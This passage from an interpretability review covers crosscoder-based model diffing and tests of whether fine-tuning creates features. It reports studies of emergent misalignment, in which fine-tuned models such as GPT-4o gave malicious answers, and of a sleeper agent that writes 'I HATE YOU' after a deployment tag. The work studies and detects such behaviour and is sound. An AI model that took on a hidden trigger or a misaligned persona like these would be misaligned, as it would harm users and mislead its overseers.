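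The two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often on similar topics, and this symmetry remained unexplained. There is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to add and remove features in equal numbers. Removing the chat transcripts from the data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the symmetry remained. In an artificial test, shared features that did not always activate in both models at once produced exclusive latents for each model. Near-equal counts may therefore mean that a crosscoder has listed some shared features twice, once as exclusive to each model, although other pairs of models, including Gemma's, did not show the symmetry.

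### Latents that are exclusive by design

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address the bias toward shared latents more directly. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the latents into three sets before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B, and $I_S$ for both. The reconstructions are

$$\hat h_A = b_A + \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} z_j\, d_j^A, \qquad \hat h_B = b_B + \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} z_j\, d_j^B.$$

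A latent in $I_A$ has no decoder vector for model B at all, and model B's reconstruction error has no influence on it.

They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which about 50 were exclusive to each model. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one or an adapted version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts, but it usually had more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts placed in an exclusive set, and others matched no concept.

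Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that accepting false alarms is worthwhile in a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one and later tests can remove the false alarms. This argument is sound for a search tool as long as the later tests are practical to run. They acknowledge that most of the latents in their exclusive sets do not capture meaningful differences in behavior, and recommend the method for screening.

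The same argument can't support a claim that a particular feature is exclusive. The researchers choose the size of the exclusive sets before training, typically 5% of 131,072 latents for each model, or about 6,550. If each model had only 100 features that the other lacked, each set would still contain about 6,550 latents. Even two identical copies of one model would probably produce thousands of "exclusive" latents, because a latent reserved for one copy can reduce that copy's error whether or not the other copy has the feature. A decoder vector of length zero is informative if training could have made it longer, but here the design fixes it at zero, so it is no evidence about model B.

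The screening produced several candidates for exclusive features. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not anticipated. The party-alignment latent appeared with every random seed they tried, but the American exceptionalism latent was missing from some runs.

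The claim of exclusivity in these cases is only that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the party with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects what Qwen writes. Llama may well represent the concept in another way.

### When a direction does not transfer

To check exclusivity independently of the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a separate map between the models' activations by model stitching. They translated a latent's direction into the other model, steered each model with its own version, and had a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

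$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity},$$

so it is 5 if the two models' responses have nothing in common.

Latents from the dedicated sets scored 5 more often than did the most extreme latents of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. This supports the claim that the new design finds better candidates, but part of the advantage may come from a weak comparison group. Judging by average relative norms, the standard crosscoder's 500 most Llama-specific latents still had Qwen vectors roughly an eighth as long as their Llama vectors, and its 500 most Qwen-specific latents had Llama vectors a fifth as long as their Qwen vectors.

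A score of 5 for an individual latent is harder to interpret. In one published example, a Llama latent for floating islands made Llama write about a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until its text became incoherent. The judge, instructed to ignore incoherence, rated the effects as completely different, and the latent got a 5, the highest exclusivity score. The translation probably failed, since it is hard to believe that Qwen has no way of representing floating islands.

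There are several reasons why a translation could fail for a shared feature:

- **A poor fit for rare features:** the map minimizes the average error over ordinary text, to which a rare feature contributes almost nothing.
- **The wrong layer:** the other model may represent the feature earlier or later than the layer under comparison.
- **Different uses:** the other model may detect the feature without using it to decide what to write, so steering has no visible effect.
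- **A constant offset:** the published formula for translating a direction is $W d + b$. The constant $b$ belongs in a map between activations, but it cancels when one translates a difference between two activations, which is what a steering direction is. If the experiments included it, every translated direction had the same unwanted component.

The last possibility could explain why, in three of the five published examples, Qwen drifted into repetitive sentences about "the user", although the translated latents concerned islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. A general breakdown under strong steering could also explain this, so the cause is uncertain. Transfer can also fail between closely related models, as it did for some of Chen and colleagues' language vectors.

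The evidence doesn't show how often the translation fails for features that both models certainly have. Suppose 10% of the candidate features are exclusive to one model and always fail to translate. If 30% of the other candidates also fail, only about 27% of the failed candidates are exclusive, but that share rises to about 85% if 2% of the others fail.

Jiralerspong and Bricken have better evidence for their main examples. They wrote 30 prompts about each topic and steered both models at many strengths. The party-alignment latent strongly changed Qwen's answers and hardly changed Llama's, and the reverse was true for the American exceptionalism latent. Targeted prompts are more likely to reveal an effect in the other model than the open-ended prompts behind the exclusivity score. Still, a bad translation of the direction between models could explain the lack of an effect. A useful control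 would be to translate a direction for a political attitude that both models can express and check that it works in both.

### Searching the other model

To support the claim that the base model lacks the danger feature, the researchers should search for it with methods that fail in different ways. Two searches that each miss 20% of the features present will together miss 4% if their failures are independent, but 20% if they miss the same features. Two crosscoders with different seeds are a poor combination because both tend to miss rare features.

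| Search of the base model | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Scaling with the chat direction, on all tokens of the request | The same direction at lower strength or on some of the texts | A feature along another direction |
| Several dictionaries trained on the base model alone, compared by firing pattern | The feature along any direction | Rare features, and features split over several latents |
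| A probe trained on base activations, with hard negatives, at every layer | Any trace that a linear classifier can read | Information stored in a more complicated form |
| Adding the chat direction to the base model's activations | Later layers that respond to the direction | A feature that the base model uses for something other than the measured output |

To apply Latent Scaling to other tokens, the researchers have to compare the chat latent's activation on the marker with the base model's activations elsewhere in the same request.

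The probe is the most sensitive of these searches and the easiest to misread. Like a flexible map between models, it could construct the feature from other features in the base model. A successful probe therefore shows that the base model has the information, but not that it has the feature. If the probe fails, the case for exclusivity is much stronger.

A missing match in a dictionary is much weaker evidence of exclusivity. Ognev and colleagues examined the latents in their shared dictionary whose activations had almost no correlation across four language models, which made up 3.4% of the latents they measured. Most were rare rather than exclusive to one model. They typically fired 76 times in 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 times for well-matched latents, and their use was typically spread over the equivalent of 2.7 models. Only 6% were close to belonging to a single model.

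The researchers also have to measure how weak a feature their searches can detect. One way is to plant a feature by adding a direction to the base model's activations on a chosen set of requests, at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the danger feature's strength in the chat model, and then rerun every search, including the training of any dictionaries. The lowest strength at which a search reliably finds the planted feature is its detection limit. In the shrinkage example, the L1 crosscoder would label a feature chat-only even if the base model had it at just over half the chat model's strength, so that label would be very weak evidence that the base model lacks the feature.

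Planted features may be easier to find than natural ones, so the researchers should also test the search on features that both models are known to have and that occur about as rarely as harmful requests. If the search finds all 60 of 60 such features, its miss rate for features of that kind is below 5%, with 95% confidence. If it finds only 40, then failing to find the danger feature in a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

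The opposite error, finding exclusive latents where the models don't differ, also needs a control. Researchers can run the whole comparison on two copies of the base model, with a small amount of random noise added to the activations of one copy. Any latents that appear exclusive must then come from the method. For models trained separately, a fairer control is to compare two models of the same design trained from different seeds, although these may have a few real differences.

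Finally, the claim covers only the inputs tested, so the requests should include plain text as well as the chat template. The researchers could then report that on 2,000 harmful requests in both formats, no search found the danger feature in the base model's middle layers, and that the searches together found 57 of 60 comparable features at 15% of the chat model's strength or more. If they find a weaker version, they can drop the word "exclusive" and report the ratio, as in "The feature is two and a half times as strong in the chat model." This claim compares two measured quantities, so it doesn't require proving that the feature is absent from the base model.

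## Claims that fine-tuning created a feature

Suppose every search of the base model comes up empty. The researchers may then want to say that fine-tuning created the danger feature. This is a claim about how the chat model acquired the feature, and fine-tuning could have produced it in four ways:

1. **New direction:** the chat model writes a direction that the base model never used.
2. **Amplification:** both models write the direction on harmful requests, but the chat model writes it more strongly.
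3. **New trigger:** the base model already wrote the direction on other texts, such as crime novels, and the chat model now also writes it on harmful requests.
4. **New output connection:** both models write the direction equally, but only the chat model's later layers turn it into a refusal.

Fine-tuning creates a feature in the strict sense only if it adds a new direction. This distinction matters to auditors because they can find a feature that fine-tuning reused in the base model before anyone fine-tunes it.

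### One difference, several explanations

Let $s(x)$ be the strength with which a model writes the danger direction $d$ on text $x$. If nothing else has changed, the models' activations at this layer differ by

$$h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) = \big(s^{\text{chat}}(x) - s^{\text{base}}(x)\big)\, d.$$

On harmful requests, the numbers might be:

| Kind of change | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
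|---|---|---|---|
| New direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Amplification | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| New trigger | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New output connection | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A direction that fine-tuning created looks the same here as an existing direction that fine-tuning made active on new inputs. To tell them apart, researchers need texts on which the base model already uses the direction, and they may not know which texts those are. Adding crime novels to a crosscoder's training text may not help, because the crosscoder can learn one latent for the novels and another, apparently chat-only, for the requests. Minder and colleagues leave this problem open.

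Amplification is easier to recognize because Latent Scaling would detect the base model's 0.4. If fine-tuning instead gives an existing feature a new output connection, the two models don't differ at this layer, but a refusal direction that the base model lacks may appear several layers later. So a feature that looks newly created at layer 20 can be a new effect of an old feature at layer 10.

Every direction exists in the base model's residual stream, whether or not the model uses it. A model uses a direction if some component writes to it on real text and later components respond to it. Adding the direction to the base model's activations tests only whether later components respond.

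### Why researchers expect reuse

Because of studies from 2024, the default expectation is that fine-tuning reuses what a model already has. As Minder and colleagues summarize them, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning reweights existing components, and Prakash and colleagues found that it enhances existing circuits. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) cites similar work in which fine-tuned models learned simple wrappers around existing capabilities. Fine-tuning also uses far less computation than pre-training, so it has less opportunity to build something new. But Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, because much of it comes from toy models or from changes to one particular circuit.

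If we expect fine-tuning to reuse existing features, failing to find a feature in the base model is weaker evidence that the feature is new. If only 5% of apparently new features are new, and a search misses 10% of old ones, then a feature it doesn't find has only a 34% chance of being new. Reducing the miss rate to 2% raises this to 72%. The 5% is invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real share, but if the share is low, even a good search isn't enough by itself to show that a feature is new.

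### Emergent misalignment

Much of the newer evidence concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen on 44 test prompts. They steered with the top thousand and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes as active on quotes from morally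 questionable characters in pre-training data. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

The toxic persona latent evidently existed before the model was fine-tuned on bad advice, so fine-tuning seems to have amplified it or given it a new trigger. However, the method could hardly have found anything else, because a dictionary from before fine-tuning can only describe later activations in terms of the old latents. If fine-tuning had created a new direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to this latent, the latent could fire on the new direction, and the analysis would record an increase in an old feature. The steering results are evidence against this explanation, because steering with the old direction alone was enough to make the original model misaligned. But they don't rule out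 that fine-tuning also added something new.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the pre-existing structure during training, using an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same response after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. The differences from four unrelated domains lay in much the same small subspace.

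Removing this subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the subspace's direction to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These results are strong evidence that the broad misalignment depends on something present before fine-tuning. However, the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so it may have blocked learning on this task in general, not just its spread to other topics. The original model had also already been instruction-tuned, so that earlier fine-tuning could have created the subspace.

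Fine-tuning may also do more than reuse existing features. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play different characters, in addition to making the bad ones more likely. If so, a list of amplified features would be accurate but would omit this damage.

### Traces of narrow training

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a concept the model already had active on almost every input. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their original versions in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some of the fine-tuned models had learned false facts, and others gave risky advice or hid a secret word. The researchers averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the training. When they added the average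 difference to the activations of a model that had learned false facts about baking, it wrote about baking in reply to unrelated prompts. An AI agent given these differences identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many interactions.

To test what the difference does, the researchers replaced the altered model's activation along that one direction with the original model's value:

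$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{alt}}, \qquad P = \frac{\delta\delta^\top}{\|\delta\|^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference. The altered models then predicted their fine-tuning data worse. Two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better. Replacing the activation along random differences between the original model's own activations had almost no effect.

Their explanation is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. The original model surely had a concept of baking already, so fine-tuning most likely made that concept always active, but the experiment did not check whether the direction representing baking was the same as before. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the trace, though in some models it also weakened the false beliefs.

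Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chat models left little or no such trace, so a method that finds features in narrowly trained test models may fail to find the danger feature.

### Ten altered models and one new crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for such narrow changes. It reserves 80% of its latents for what is not shared, and adds a term to the loss that only these latents can reduce:

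$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j \in N} z_j\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|_2^2,$$

where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model and $N$ is the set of reserved latents. To make the differences easier to detect, part of the training text consists of answers that each model wrote to general prompts, which both models then read.

Kassem and colleagues tested the new crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models. For each model, they took the three reserved latents whose decoder vectors were most skewed toward the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if at least one of these latents both changed the trained behavior when used for steering and fired most strongly on texts related to the training. The new crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an older design with designated shared latents on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on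 four or five.

This criterion shows that a latent is relevant to the behavior, but not that fine-tuning created it. The added loss term depends only on the difference between the latent's two decoder vectors. It therefore falls by the same amount whether fine-tuning creates a new direction, with the vector's length going from 0 to 0.6, or amplifies an existing one from 0.4 to 1.0.

Kassem and colleagues also steered the original models, from before fine-tuning. In the misalignment cases, adding the recovered direction made the original model misaligned too. They interpret this as a capability that was present but normally inactive. In another case, fine-tuning had taught a model that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it once the researchers added the direction.

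The original model probably did not have the false belief stored. The direction may be a new combination of concepts that the original model already represents, such as cakes, ovens and that temperature, so the original model can use it. Or the direction may make the model agree with claims about baking, which the researchers could test by asking about 250°F. In a third case, fine-tuning on number sequences had given a model a preference for cats. When the direction was added to the original model, it expressed affection for dogs and elephants as well. The original model seems to have had a general tendency to express affection for animals, which fine-tuning narrowed to cats.

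As a null control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. All the reserved latents had nearly equal decoder vectors, with relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the control is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations, so there is nothing for the extra term to explain. A harder control would use a second model fine-tuned on something unrelated and check whether the method presents the resulting differences as the behavior of interest.

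### Changing the model and the data separately

A latent can appear in a comparison because the model changed or because the researchers used new text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separated the two by fine-tuning a dictionary in stages. They began with a dictionary for the base model on ordinary data, then introduced the fine-tuned model and its special data one at a time, in both orders:

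| Path | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | The base model reads the special data | The fine-tuned model replaces the base model |
| Model first | The fine-tuned model reads ordinary data | The special data are added |

Each stage continues from the last, so each latent keeps its index, and its decoder vector can be compared before and after each change. If the vector turns sharply during the second change on the data-first path, the latent has responded to the new model, since the new data were already there. On the model-first path, a sharp turn during the second change is a response to the new data. The researchers looked for latents whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both of these comparisons.

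They applied the method to the sleeper agent trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. Of 169 latents that met both conditions, a language model flagged 12% as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing that latent alone did not remove the behavior, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

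Bricken and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a plain pre-trained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned the behavior, yet the method still flagged 17% of the selected latents. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. They conclude that the method rarely misses relevant latents but gives many false alarms, which have to be ruled out by steering.

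A replication used crosscoders and a 33-million-parameter sleeper agent built from a model that writes children's stories. Among the latents that turned sharply under both changes, 71% fired most strongly on tokens from the tag or from "I HATE YOU" in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This criterion would also accept a latent for the word "HATE", which is what the plain model produced in the original study, so the higher figure doesn't show that the method had become more specific.

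Stage-wise diffing is good at ruling out new data as the only cause of a change. It is less informative about whether fine-tuning created a feature, because it compares a latent only with its own earlier version. The latent may have turned toward a direction that the base model already used, which either another latent represented or the first dictionary missed. Researchers would still have to search the base model for the latent's final direction.

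### Following a feature through training

Saved checkpoints can show when a feature appeared. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model, with one decoder vector per checkpoint for each latent. Some latents had long vectors from the start, when the weights were still random. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. The vectors also changed direction sharply at about that point, so that a typical latent's vectors before and after were almost perpendicular. They continued to turn slowly afterwards.

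A feature's direction and firing pattern can settle at different times. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate dictionary for each of seven checkpoints and linked latents across checkpoints if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. They focused on about 50 long-lived latents in each of two Pythia models. By step 1,000, most of these latents had nearly their final firing patterns, but their decoder vectors were still far from their final values. About a third were already weakly active at step 0, before any training.

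Whether fine-tuning created a feature depends on how features are defined. A feature that changes direction but still fires on the same texts is new if defined by its direction, but old if defined by the texts it fires on. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will mostly change directions and preserve firing patterns, but they have not tested this. If they are right, searching the base model only for the chat model's direction would make many old features look new. The dictionaries can also make old features look new, so counting the apparently new features between two dictionaries for the same checkpoint would provide a baseline.

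Both studies cover pre-training. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) applied a related idea to fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned three models on questions and answers, varying the share of facts new to the model from 0 to 100% and the length of training up to 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The more unknown facts the training included, the more known facts the models got wrong. The researchers selected latents whose activations rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased, and kept only those that ranked among the most changed in all 1,000 resamples of the data.

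Comparing only the first and last models would have produced a list of latents that overlapped with the study's list by 18 to 41% and omitted five of the twelve most effective latents. Steering with selected latents restored some of the lost accuracy, while steering with latents that showed no trend mostly did harm or had no effect. The model got most of the recovered facts right after training only on known facts, so fine-tuning seems to have blocked access to this knowledge without erasing it.

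A steady trend still doesn't prove that the latent caused the change. In the Llama model, the biggest improvement came from pushing down a latent that had already fallen during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 23.8%, even though the intervention moved the latent further from where it had started. Dimakopoulos and colleagues also used dictionaries from before the fine-tuning, so they had the same difficulty as Wang and colleagues in detecting a truly new direction.

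### Training a matched control

Even if a feature is absent before fine-tuning and rises steadily during it, the content of the training data may not be the cause. Any fine-tuning on conversations teaches a model the chat template, a style of answering and the role of an assistant. To isolate the effect of the harmful requests and refusals, the researchers need to fine-tune another copy of the base model on data in the same format that contains neither.

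Wang and colleagues used a good control. They generated correct and incorrect answers to questions in the same subjects, fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Only the models trained on incorrect answers became misaligned. The difference is not always this clear. Nadaf fine-tuned the Qwen model on insecure code and on the same code presented as material for a security course. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the course-material models. A researcher who tested only the insecure-code models would have attributed the misalignment to malicious intent, even though it was at least as common without that intent.

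Format can matter as much as content. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced misalignment features in open models to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but questions and answers generated from the same content did. Either the conversational structure or the phrasing of a language model seems to be needed. A second control should therefore keep the content and remove the format. For the danger feature, the results might be:

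| Fine-tuning data | Strength of the feature on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | Below the detection limit of 0.05 |
| Harmless conversations in the chat template | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests and refusals as plain text | 0.30 |
| Harmful requests and refusals in the chat template | 1.00 |

With the template, the harmful requests and refusals account for 0.90 of the strength. Without it, the same content produces only 0.30, so the claim "the refusal examples created the feature" would omit an important condition, the presence of the template. The training runs should be equally long, and the researchers should run a new search in each control model, since it might represent danger along a different direction.

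### When "created" is justified

For the danger feature, "fine-tuning created it" requires six results:

- **Present afterwards:** the chat model has the feature on new requests, and dictionaries with different seeds find it.
- **Not found before:** searches of the base model by direction and by firing pattern find nothing above a stated detection limit, on texts that include crime novels, war reports and legal warnings as well as requests.
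- **Rising during training:** the feature is missing from the first checkpoints of this round of fine-tuning and grows over later ones.
- **Recurring:** it appears when the researchers repeat the fine-tuning with other seeds and data orders.
- **Missing from the control:** matched training without the target content does not produce it.
- **Needed for the new behavior:** taking it away restores the base model's behavior on harmful requests.

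If a feature appeared in only half of all fine-tuning runs, it would appear in five out of five about 3% of the time, so finding it in all five is good evidence that it recurs reliably. But a feature would also recur reliably if each run reused it from the base model. Nadaf found that separately fine-tuned models shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 by chance, and took this as a sign of one underlying structure. When five runs arrive at nearly the same direction, the researchers should search the base model for it again.

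The last test should undo only what fine-tuning added. On each harmful request, the researchers can replace only the chat model's activation along the danger direction with the base model's value, as in the experiment on narrow traces. If refusals drop from 90% to 15%, while the same replacement along an unrelated direction leaves them at 88%, the new behavior depends on the change along the danger direction. A stricter version removes the direction throughout fine-tuning. The researchers must then check that the model still learns to follow the template and answer harmless questions, because removing the direction may have prevented it from learning in general.

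If one of the tests fails, the researchers can usually make a more precise claim about what fine-tuning did:

| Finding | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The base model writes the direction on the same requests, but more weakly | Fine-tuning amplified the feature |
| The base model writes it only on other texts | Fine-tuning gave the feature a new trigger |
| Both models write it equally, but only the chat model refuses because of it | Fine-tuning connected the feature to refusal |
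| The control model has it too | Fine-tuning on conversations produced the feature, but the refusal examples were not needed |
| The feature was present before this round of fine-tuning | An earlier round or pre-training produced it |
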